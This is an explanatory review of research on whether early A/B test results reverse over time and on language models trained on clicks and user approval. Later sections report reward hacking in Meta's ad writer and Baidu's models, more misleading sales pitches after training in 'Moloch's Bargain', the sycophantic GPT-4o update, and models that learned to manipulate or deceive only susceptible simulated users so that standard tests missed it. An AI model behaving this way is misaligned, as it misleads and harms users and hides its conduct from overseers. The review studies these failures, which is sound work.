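In an August 2026 paper, Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 people who run such tests, drawn from 15 platforms and four universities. The organizers had drafted a list of propositions from published evidence and their own experience, and the participants spent eight hours discussing and revising them. Most did not consider reversals a common problem. They also thought that published work overstates how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting than effects that keep their sign.

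Participants expected more reversals after changes to content quality or relevance, such as the removal of Facebook's clickbait terms. They also named "hyper monetization" in games, where a company extracts more money from players until too many quit. Sigerson and colleagues cite no published experiment on games, so their only support for that example is what participants said.

Their remaining example was pricing, where results can reverse even if no customer is disappointed. Suppose a host on the rental site Airbnb offers a room for a night in August. Someone would book it in May at a low price, or in July at a higher one. A two-week test in May would record a sale only at the low price, even though the host would earn more at the higher price. Airbnb's researchers call this distortion lead-day bias, after the days between a booking and the stay. The company's pricing tests typically last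 four months.

Evidence from the workshop was less reassuring about how well short tests estimate the size of effects. On social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect followed the kind of curve that fitted Google's ad experiments, a two-week test would capture only about 28 percent of it. The early test of Pinterest's badges pointed to the right launch decision but overstated the gain, showing 7 percent when only 2.5 percent eventually remained.

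### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best published count. It covers 200 Netflix tests that compared 1,098 new versions of personalization algorithms, which decide what to recommend to each member, with the existing ones. For each version, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days, then checked whether Netflix would have made the same launch decision with the full 63 days of data. They assumed Netflix would launch any version with a statistically significant gain. The early and late decisions agreed about 95 percent of the time.

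Most of that agreement was easy to achieve, because about 79 percent of the versions had no significant effect even after two months. Of the versions that the early data would have launched, 79 percent also qualified at two months. The early data found 65 percent of all the versions that qualified. Together, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Launch at two months | Do not launch at two months |
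|---|---|---|
| Launch at two weeks | 62 | 17 |
| Do not launch at two weeks | 34 | 887 |

Never launching anything would have matched the two-month decision about 90 percent of the time. It is more impressive that following the early data would not have led to the launch of any version that proved significantly harmful at two months.

Still, the comparison was poorly suited to finding late reversals. The two-month figure is an average over all 63 days, including the 14 that produced the prediction. If a version raised viewing by 1 percent for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2 percent for the next seven, the average would still be slightly positive. Nine weeks is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to react. The researchers also compared early and late values of the same metric, so their result can't be used to establish whether clicks predict retention.

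Luck can also make early and late results agree. If one group happens to contain keener viewers, it will probably look better at both two weeks and two months, even if the new version does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe how to expose this problem by reshuffling the records of who got which version. The reshuffling removes any real effects, yet analysts still find strong relationships between the apparent effects on different metrics.

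### What Microsoft and Perion found

Sigerson and colleagues note that Microsoft did not find a single significant reversal, but they leave out that this finding concerned only novelty and primacy effects. Kohavi and colleagues also saw little value in extending a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. A company that stops such tests then will rarely learn which early losses would have become gains.

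Their preferred measure of satisfaction, sessions per user, has a further problem. The margin of error for a percentage effect is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ average) ÷ √(number of users).

At Bing, extending a test over a month barely made the measurement of sessions per user more precise. More users joined, but the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the average, which nearly canceled out the benefit of the added users. A real loss of loyalty could therefore remain statistically insignificant however long the test ran, unless more users took part each day.

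In *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments*, Schamroth, Gat Kahlon and colleagues (2019) re-examined 123 tests at Perion, an advertising technology company. The standard verdict after 14 days was still right after 60 days in 112 of them, or 91 percent. Reversals account for at most the other 11, about 9 percent, because some of those may have been real differences that the early test was too weak to detect.

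One of Perion's reversals came from a test of display ads on its search home page, with about 98,000 users in each group. The table gives the total revenue per user up to each date.

| | 14 days | 28 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With display ads | $0.278 | $0.397 | $0.483 | $0.538 |
| Without display ads | $0.272 | $0.394 | $0.488 | $0.549 |
| Difference | +2.2% | +0.8% | −1.0% | −2.0% |

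After two weeks, the company declared the ads the winner and developers began adding them to the home page. The later totals include the early gain, so they understate the loss that followed. Between day 14 and day 90, the group with ads brought in 26.0 cents per user, about 6 percent less than the other group's 27.7 cents. Schamroth and colleagues explain that people clicked on the ads at first, but more of them then stopped using the site.

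Perion could have noticed the trend sooner. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's daily results from the first 14 days and extended it past that period. They repeated this many times with randomly redrawn errors to see how often one group came out ahead. This method picked the right winner in 119 of the 123 tests. Signs of at least some reversals therefore appear in the early daily data, but a company can miss them if it looks only at the two-week total.

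### Which tests last long enough

Sigerson and colleagues found only about seven platforms that had tested single features for three months or more. Those tests are not a random sample, because teams tend to end ordinary tests early if the effect is very large, good or bad, and reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Tests of bad changes are especially likely to end early, so there is less evidence about how losses develop than about how gains do.

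Reversals can look too common if researchers publish the striking ones and ignore stable results, and too rare if companies stop measuring after two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The Netflix and Perion figures make it likely that reversals within two months affect well under a tenth of ordinary changes, but nobody has published a comparable count for effects after a year.

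Changes that each look beneficial alone can also do harm together. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* describes such cases, found with long holdouts, in which the combined effect was negative over several months, but it gives no figures. One possible cause is that each change does some later harm, but too little for its own test to detect. A count of reversals in single tests would miss these cases.

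The workshop's experts judged reversals in what platforms measure, mainly revenue and use. By those measures, a change that leaves people with a false belief could look equally good after one week and after one year, as Amazon's difficult cancellation process probably would have.

### Predicting a later effect

The simplest predictor of a later effect is the short-run effect on the same metric, which researchers call an autosurrogate. If past changes had twice as large an effect on daily active users after six months as after one week, an analyst can estimate the six-month effect of a new change by doubling its one-week effect. Workshop participants said that more elaborate methods often predict no better. Autosurrogates work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, and for new products or radical changes to existing ones.

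A company can also use a different early metric, and the best choice depends on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, applied this idea to 307 tests of a recommendation system. They rate a proxy by how closely its measured effect follows the true long-run effect:

quality = r ÷ √(1 + noise/signal).

Here, r is the correlation between a change's true effects on the proxy and on the long-run outcome. The signal is the variance of the true effect on the proxy across changes, and the noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new test.

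Suppose r is 0.5 for clicks and 0.9 for return visits, but return visits are much harder to measure. In a small test, noise/signal is 0.2 for clicks and 8 for return visits, so clicks score 0.46 and return visits score 0.30. With 20 times as many users, clicks score 0.50 and return visits score 0.76. A small company may therefore have a good statistical reason to rely on clicks, even if it knows they are a mediocre predictor of long-run results. The same should apply to a large company that splits its audience into thousands of small groups to test thousands of messages.

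The surrogate index, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed, combines several early measurements. An analyst first uses past records to estimate the average later outcome, Y, for people with given early behavior, S, and background, X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

In the new test, the analyst calculates this prediction for each person and compares the averages of the two groups. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions that the method needs:

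- **Unconfounded assignment.** Nothing that affects the outcome also determines who gets which version, apart from recorded background. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** For people with the same early behavior and background, the version they got makes no further difference to the later outcome.
- **Comparability.** Early behavior and background predict the later outcome in the same way in the past records and in the new test.

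*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) applies the method to discounts for subscribers. Surrogacy there means that a discount affects later retention and revenue only through things the company can already observe, such as how much people read and pay in the first months. If a discount also lowered the price people considered normal without changing their early behavior, the index would not reflect the later loss.

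Permanent changes are a more general problem, because they keep affecting people after the test ends. Hartog and colleagues checked the surrogate index's assumptions in their 196 DoorDash experiments. If surrogacy and comparability held and the relationships were linear, the effects of changes should follow the same trend over time as the metrics themselves, but the trends differed by far more than chance would explain. They therefore predict a late effect from the early and late effects of similar past experiments, without modeling individual customers. This was more accurate than simplified versions of the surrogate index, but the researchers lacked the individual records needed to compare it with the full method.

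### A good correlation with the wrong sign

The most serious failure of a proxy is the surrogate paradox. In the version most relevant here, a change improves the proxy, and improving the proxy improves the outcome on average, yet the change makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines this version formally.

Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain how this could happen at a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. Suppose a service has 500 regular viewers and 500 occasional ones, and redesigns its home page to promote long series:

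| | Regular viewers | Occasional viewers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a month, old page | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Hours a month, new page | 24 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Subscribed after a year, old page | 90% | 58% | 74% |
| Subscribed after a year, new page | 90% | 52% | 71% |

In the records from the old page, each additional hour of viewing goes with 2 percentage points more retention. An analyst who fits a straight line to them gets

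predicted retention = 50% + 2 × hours.

A new page raises average viewing by an hour and a half, so an analyst predicts that retention will rise from 74 to 77 percent. Instead, it falls to 71 percent. The regular viewers were going to stay anyway, so their four extra hours didn't affect retention. The occasional viewers lost only one hour each, but that loss strongly affected whether they kept paying.

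More data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Workshop participants expected traits such as free time to bias predictions from ordinary records, and warned that the margins of error can be misleadingly narrow. But two organizations used such predictions and reported that these usually led to the same launch decisions as the actual long-term results.

Past experiments can avoid this problem. Random assignment gives both groups the same amount of free time on average, so if changes that increase viewing also increase retention, free time can't be the reason. With enough experiments, the streaming service might learn that the first few hours of viewing each month affect retention much more than the twentieth. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in its index, and most companies have too few.

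Some people can be harmed even when the average is correct. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work that calculates limits on how many people could be worse off in the long run despite an improvement in the proxy.

### Notifications every seven days

A proxy can also predict long-run results well for years, then fail once a team starts trying to raise it. In one workshop participant's example of what the paper calls "metric gaming", a company finds that changes that raised engagement on day 7 in past experiments also tended to raise it on day 60. A team judged on the day-7 figure could then try to raise it by sending everybody a notification every seven days.

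Suppose that for every 1 percent more people an app's past changes brought back on day 7, they also brought back 0.6 percent more on day 60. Those changes made the app more useful, which gave people a reason to return on both days. A new notification brings back 5 percent more people on day 7, so the company predicts a 3 percent gain on day 60. But the notification doesn't make the app more useful, so the real gain on day 60 could be zero, or negative if people turn notifications off.

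An automated system that tests sending times and keeps the one with the best day-7 figure could arrive at the same schedule without anyone on the team intending it. Its designers would then need new long experiments, because the old ones contain no information about how that schedule affects people.

For the same reason, participants thought a surrogate index works only for the kind of experiment it came from. An index based on notification tests could give badly wrong predictions for a new ranking, and even for notifications it can become outdated as the messages change.

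### Clicks against later spending at Amazon

A 2026 experiment at Amazon compared a click-based measure of satisfaction with one based on later spending (Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues, *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*). It tested software that arranges search results and themed boxes of products on a page. Two new versions of the software favored pages that showed the brand a shopper had searched for, but gave different weights to a match at the top, middle or bottom of the page.

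One version took its weights from where people click, and the other from estimates of how a brand match in each position affects spending over the next 12 weeks. The researchers made these estimates by comparing similar shoppers who made the same search on the same day from the same area but saw pages of different quality. The control version had no measure of satisfaction.

| | Weights from clicks | Weights from later spending |
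|---|---|---|
| Weight on top, middle and bottom | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.63, 0.37, 0 |
| Short-term revenue, compared with control | +0.04% | +0.05% |
| Long-term revenue, compared with control | −0.001% | +0.005% |
| Search CTR, compared with control | +0.02% | +0.02% |

The click-based version's effect on revenue technically reversed sign, from a short-term gain to a long-term loss. But the loss was only $10 per million dollars of sales, and the whole difference between the two versions was $60. Lahiri and colleagues report that all these effects were statistically significant, which is possible only because Amazon has so many customers. The test ran for one month, so some of the long-term figure may be a forecast.

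The two sets of weights were similar, which limited how far the results could differ. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that optimize only for clicks, but it suggests that a company can replace a click-based measure with a longer-term one without losing clicks.

### Where persuasive messages belong

The Netflix result may not apply to persuasive messages, because recommending a film differs from urging someone to donate. Some messages closely resemble clickbait. If a shop announces the "final hours" of a sale and repeats the sale a week later, customers can see that the claim was false and trust the next email less. Other messages resemble ordinary product changes, because they are accurate or useful and leave people with nothing to regret.

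A false claim that people never discover may also behave like an ordinary change. Someone who donates after reading an invented statistic may feel good about the donation for years and give again. Whether a message's short-run results later reverse probably depends on whether recipients can find out that it misled them and whether the sender needs anything from them afterward, and perhaps much less on how manipulative the message is.

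Reversals could also be more common than the workshop's estimate implies because of how a system chooses its messages. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 possible messages raise donations by up to 3 percent both now and later, while the other ten raise them by 8 percent now and reduce them later. Only 1 percent of the messages reverse, but a system that picks the message with the best early result will always pick one of those ten. None of the early winners in the Netflix tests proved significantly harmful, which suggests that this isn't a routine problem. But Netflix was comparing recommendation algorithms, and searching through thousands of messages gives a system many more chances to pick an extreme case.

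A charity could test this by randomly splitting its supporters into two groups. For six months, one group would get the messages with the best early response, and the other would get messages drawn at random from the same pool. The charity would then send both groups identical plain messages, much as Google did with its ads, and compare how many people responded. If fewer people in the first group did, its messages would belong with the changes whose early gains tend to reverse. The charity would also have to ask both groups what they believed about its work, because supporters who had been misled might keep giving.

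## Language models trained on clicks and user approval, 2023 to 2026

A language model trained on people's responses can write messages that are likely to get a response, whereas a charity that picks the best of a thousand messages still needs someone to write them. The training pushes everything the model writes toward whatever got a response before. Advertising platforms could train and use such models with real customers early because they had years of records linking an ad's wording to its clicks.

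### How Meta trained an ad writer on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ads. For example, a bookshop owner types in a line about spending the weekend with a new book, the tool suggests variations, and the owner picks up to five versions to run. At first, the language model behind the tool was trained only to imitate examples of good rewriting. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which was trained on what Facebook users had clicked.

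Meta began the training with old ads in which advertisers had tested several of their own texts with the same picture and target audience. It collected about 7 million pairs of these texts, each text shown at least 2,000 times, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. Because only the wording differed within a pair, a better picture could not explain the difference.

Meta then used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any ad text a score, r. The scores are meant to satisfy

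P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If the reward model gives two texts equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a half-point lead raises a text's chance to 62 percent. On pairs left out of its training, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wording is probably a small part of why people click, and many pairs must have been close to a tie. But a reward model that is only slightly better than chance can still change how a language model writes if it scores enough drafts.

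The third step was reinforcement learning, in which the ad writer produces a text, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce texts like those that scored well. The quantity it maximized was

r − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the text).

The drift penalty keeps the writer close to ordinary language, and the length penalty was necessary because the writer tended to produce longer and longer ads. Even with both penalties, the scores kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. The writer was producing text that the reward model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues dealt with it by choosing an earlier version of the writer, using another reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments to guide the choice.

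Meta tested AdLlama with 34,849 American advertisers from February 16 to April 25, 2024. It gave a random half of them AdLlama and the rest an improved version of the imitating model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a CTR of about 3.3 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the others. The relative gain was 6.7 percent, with a margin of error from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent. The AdLlama group also created 18.5 percent more ad variations. This may explain some of the gain, since Facebook's software favors the variations that perform best and had more to choose from.

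### What the Facebook test left out

The test measured clicks, showings and the number of ads and variations that advertisers created, but nothing that happened after a click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used click-through rate as a proxy for conversions, which they considered too rare and noisy to train on. They still call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That would follow only if the extra clicks were worth about as much as the old ones, but wording that makes idle readers curious could bring in visitors who never buy.

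Ten weeks might have been long enough for some ad blindness to develop, but the test could not have detected it because Meta randomized advertisers, not the people who saw their ads. The same person could see ads from both the AdLlama group and the other group. If seeing AdLlama's ads led people to ignore ads, clicks would fall in both groups and the comparison would hardly change. To detect this effect, Meta would need a long experiment that randomizes the people who see the ads, like Google's.

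### Product titles that beat the human ones

AdLlama learned from existing ads written by people. Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company, instead trained a model on the live results of machine-written text. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model wrote five titles for each of 200,000 products, and the shopping platform showed them alongside the human-written titles for two weeks. Whenever a machine-written title got a higher CTR than the human-written one, the pair became a training example.

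Two weeks of clicks on an obscure product provide very little information, and an early attempt that weighted all pairs equally produced titles that beat the human ones for only 42 percent of products. The researchers therefore ran the same test twice in parallel. They halved a pair's weight if its winner lost in the second test, and increased it if the winner's lead was large.

In a two-week test on a million other products, the final model's titles won 60 percent of the time and raised CTR by 4.76 percent. A model that was only instructed to write titles, with no training on clicks, lowered CTR by almost 10 percent. After the platform adopted the system in late 2024, the gain over human titles was smaller, with CTR up 1.11 percent and revenue per thousand showings up 1.02 percent. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence of business value, and it suggests that the gain persisted outside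 the test. But if advertisers paid by the click, revenue would have risen with clicks even if shoppers bought nothing more.

### Conversions, variety and tired readers

The Chinese search company Baidu trained its ad-writing model on more than clicks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *RELATE* that advertisers want conversions and that readers respond less to text they keep seeing, which the researchers call text fatigue. A model trained on a single score makes fatigue more likely because it tends to settle on a few high-scoring phrases and use them everywhere.

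Baidu's reward therefore combines the predicted share of showings that lead to a click and then a conversion with terms for variety, accuracy, relevance and compliance with advertising rules. To see what each term did, the researchers added them one at a time and compared the models at the same point in training:

| Rewards in use | Predicted conversions per showing | Variety | Accuracy, relevance and compliance |
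|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Accuracy, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system, with some penalties tied to specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but cut variety by more than half and lowered the accuracy score by a quarter. Restoring variety and accuracy reduced predicted conversions by more than half. The actual drop may have been smaller, because these are a model's predictions and some of the highest ones could be reward hacking of the kind Meta saw.

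In a live test, the full system produced 9.19 percent more conversions per showing than Baidu's older ad-writing system. A newer model that only imitated successful ads had gained 5.25 percent over the older system, so reinforcement learning improved on that model by about 3.7 percent.

RELATE extends optimization from the click to the purchase, but not to whether the customer responds to the next ad. Only the variety term in its reward is aimed at later responses. This term penalizes phrases that are common across all the generated ads, whether or not any one reader has seen them before. It assumes that readers tire less quickly when ads are more varied, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether they did. Google, by contrast, used experiments to estimate the later loss in responses before including that loss in its auction.

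### Simulated customers and misleading pitches

Baidu could measure and correct the fall in accuracy, which was a side effect. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the same side effect in sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In training, a language model, GPT-4o mini, stood in for real customers. It played 20 characters, read two competing messages, gave its thoughts on each and chose one.

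For the sales task, El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write pitches for real electronics listed on Amazon. One method trained each model on the pitches that most of the simulated customers preferred. The other also taught it to predict what the customers thought. A larger model then compared new pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any that misrepresented the product.

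| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods, and "sales" means simulated choices. The 14 percent rise is about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Qwen became more misleading while winning hardly any more often, so it doesn't appear to have traded accuracy for sales. Its training may have rewarded a livelier style that happened to include more errors.

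The results for social media were also mixed. The share of posts with false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen under the second method but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama. Still, misleading or harmful content increased in most comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

In El and Zou's test of 925 pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated result. They judged which description made them more likely to buy, but they spent no money. Neither they nor the simulated customers ever received a product that failed to match its description. The experiment suggests that training on immediate choices can increase false claims, but it does not test whether disappointed customers would stop responding.

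### Clicks without purchases in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads to some American users of ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. The ads are labeled cards below the chatbot's answers, and only people on the free tier or the cheap "Go" tier see them. OpenAI states in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it wants the ads to pay for broader access while "maintaining the trust people place in ChatGPT".

ChatGPT ads did reasonably well on clicks but less well on sales. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*, reports that click-through rates exceeded 1 percent in four countries, based on a panel run by the analytics company Similarweb. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze studied sales records from the market intelligence company Grips Intelligence. According to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, they found that an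 American visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, a little over a third of what a visit from a Google search ad brought.

Von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, gives conversion rates from the same research of 0.37 percent for ChatGPT ads and 1.17 percent for Google's. These imply that the average order was somewhat larger through ChatGPT, about $240 compared with $209, so the whole shortfall arose because a smaller share of visitors bought anything. Of the 102 advertisers in the study, 82 percent recorded no purchases from their ChatGPT ads. Low traffic may partly explain this, since at a 0.37 percent conversion rate an advertiser with 100 visits would have a 69 percent chance of selling nothing.

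Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about 26 cents to match the return on Google's ads. The largest account with a publicly known price paid $1.72 per click, more than six times as much, though one account may not be typical.

Before ChatGPT carried ads, 2.21 percent of visits from the unpaid links in its answers ended in a purchase, six times the rate for the ads. Von Hoffman also cites Adobe Analytics, which found that American retailers' revenue per visit in September 2026 was 83 percent higher for visits from AI services than for other visits. The ads may have led to fewer purchases because they were poorly matched to the conversation. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that about 14 percent of ChatGPT ads were unrelated to the topic of the user's question, and that the share was above half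 for questions about relationships and for news and politics.

*ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* reports that conversion rates from unpaid ChatGPT links rose over time, but revenue per visit grew only moderately because the average order shrank. The study attributes the rising conversion rates to people learning to use chatbots better.

The click and revenue figures come from different data. The high click rates were recorded outside the United States, while the $0.89 visits took place within it. There is also no evidence that optimizing for clicks caused the gap. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity about a new kind of ad, as they probably did with the first banners. But a company that chose ads to run in ChatGPT by click-through rate alone would risk choosing badly, and could discover this from the first week's sales.

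One longer-term downside of ads in ChatGPT may be fewer visits to shops through its unpaid links. Kaiser and Schulze compared countries that got ads at different times with the European Union, which had none during the study. After ads arrived, ChatGPT sent shops an estimated 6 to 8 percent fewer visits through unpaid links, and the people who still came that way were as likely to buy as before. People may have trusted the answers less or used ChatGPT less, or some may have clicked on an ad instead of an unpaid link.

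### How many ads a chatbot should show

OpenAI has a strong incentive to make its ads earn more. By Kaiser and Schulze's estimate, ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, who costs the company about $5 to serve, and its projections for 2030 imply $40. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, work out when a company in this position should put an ad in an answer. Their rule is to do so only if

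immediate income from the ad > long-term value of an ad-free answer.

The right-hand side includes the chance that the person keeps using the service and eventually subscribes. It grows when people dislike ads more. The best policy also shows fewer ads when people can switch to rivals. Only the left-hand side is available within days.

Microsoft tested a new ad system in its Copilot chatbot for 20 days. The system first looks for moments when an ad is unlikely to annoy the user, then picks the ads. According to *AdsWorldEngine* (2026), it raised revenue per thousand showings by 22 percent and ad coverage by 74 percent. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully to a much smaller increase in ads, so the long-run value of Copilot's extra ads is still unknown.

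Some shops use chatbots as salespeople. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment on 100 websites with Javo, an agent trained on commercial conversations. Its main measure was revenue per visitor after subtracting refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial. This would account for returned purchases but not lost subscribers. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) calls the trial company-affiliated and reports that Javo converted a larger share of the visitors who engaged with it than a leading general-purpose model did. Visitors choose whether to engage, so this comparison is weaker than one that includes all visitors in each group.

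Other companies judge sales chatbots by having another model grade their conversations. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such grades on 60 conversations between human consultants and parents looking for partners for their adult children. The overall grade had a correlation of only 0.27 with whether the parents paid. The grade for finding out what the parents needed had a correlation of 0.37, and the grade for remembering earlier details had almost none. A chatbot trained to raise its overall grade could therefore get better at remembering details without selling more.

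### From clicks to approval

Most chatbot conversations offer nothing to buy, so developers train on signs of approval instead. Chai Research, which runs an app for talking to fictional characters, was early to train on users' actual behavior. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict which replies would keep people talking. In tests, choosing replies by the model's scores lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

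Larger developers mostly relied on paid raters, who compared two answers and chose the better one. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed a large set of such choices. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, other things being equal. They also sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a mistake to one that corrected it. Training on approval can therefore produce sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even if no developer wants it.

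Meta later trained on the reactions of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether someone will respond to an answer with a heart. The researchers combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the resulting chatbot received 28 percent more hearts, but the researchers found reward hacking when they gave the hearts too much weight.

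### A flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

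An invented example shows how a reasonable new reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings are worth 5 points for the honest answer and 8 for the flattering one. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest answer = 8 − 3w

flattering answer = 6 + 2w.

Training favors the honest answer when the ratings have less than 40 percent of the weight. Above that, it favors flattery, even though the main reward still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin.

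OpenAI had run an A/B test before the launch, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead because of the other results. In its first explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later called going ahead with the launch the wrong decision.

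A November 2025 New York Times report by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries complicates that explanation, which sounds like a case of an early gain followed by a later loss. Employees they interviewed said that people in the test preferred the flattering version and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. A test of return visits would therefore have supported the launch too.

The update was live for only a few days, so nobody knows whether those people would have kept coming back. Many users found the flattery ridiculous, and some might have learned to discount the chatbot's praise, as people learned to ignore banner ads. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many people complained that the company restored the old one for paying customers within days. Some users had missed its warmth, although the restored model was not the withdrawn update.

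### Learning whom to manipulate

The GPT-4o update flattered nearly everyone, which made the problem easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the problem could be harder to see. They trained small language models on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy, booking travel and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when doing so earned higher ratings. One advised a simulated recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

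In some experiments, only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognize them from the conversation and behaved well with the rest. Suppose manipulation earns 9 points from a susceptible user but 2 from anyone else, while an honest answer earns 6 from everybody. A model that can't tell users apart does best by being honest. One that can tell them apart earns

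0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06

points on average, compared with 6 for constant honesty. The difference is tiny, but training continues to reward it. A developer who looked at average ratings, or read a few hundred random conversations, could easily miss what had changed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also often missed the manipulation. Mixing in safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Susceptibility was written into the simulated users' roles, so the result was clearer than it would be with real people, who rate few of their conversations and whose weaknesses are harder to recognize.

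In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at real user ratings. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases in which it might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or writing a message for the user to send to a partner word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others, so training on their ratings could make such conversations more common.

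### Flattery and the wish to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either flattered or challenged them. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered or challenged them. After the live conversations, those who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

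Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. The version published in the journal Science in 2026 had more than 2,400 participants in all and found the same overall pattern.

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Agreement made people more extreme and more certain in their views, yet they tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased. This may be why people don't object to flattery, since someone who mistakes it for a fair assessment has no reason to trust the next answer less.

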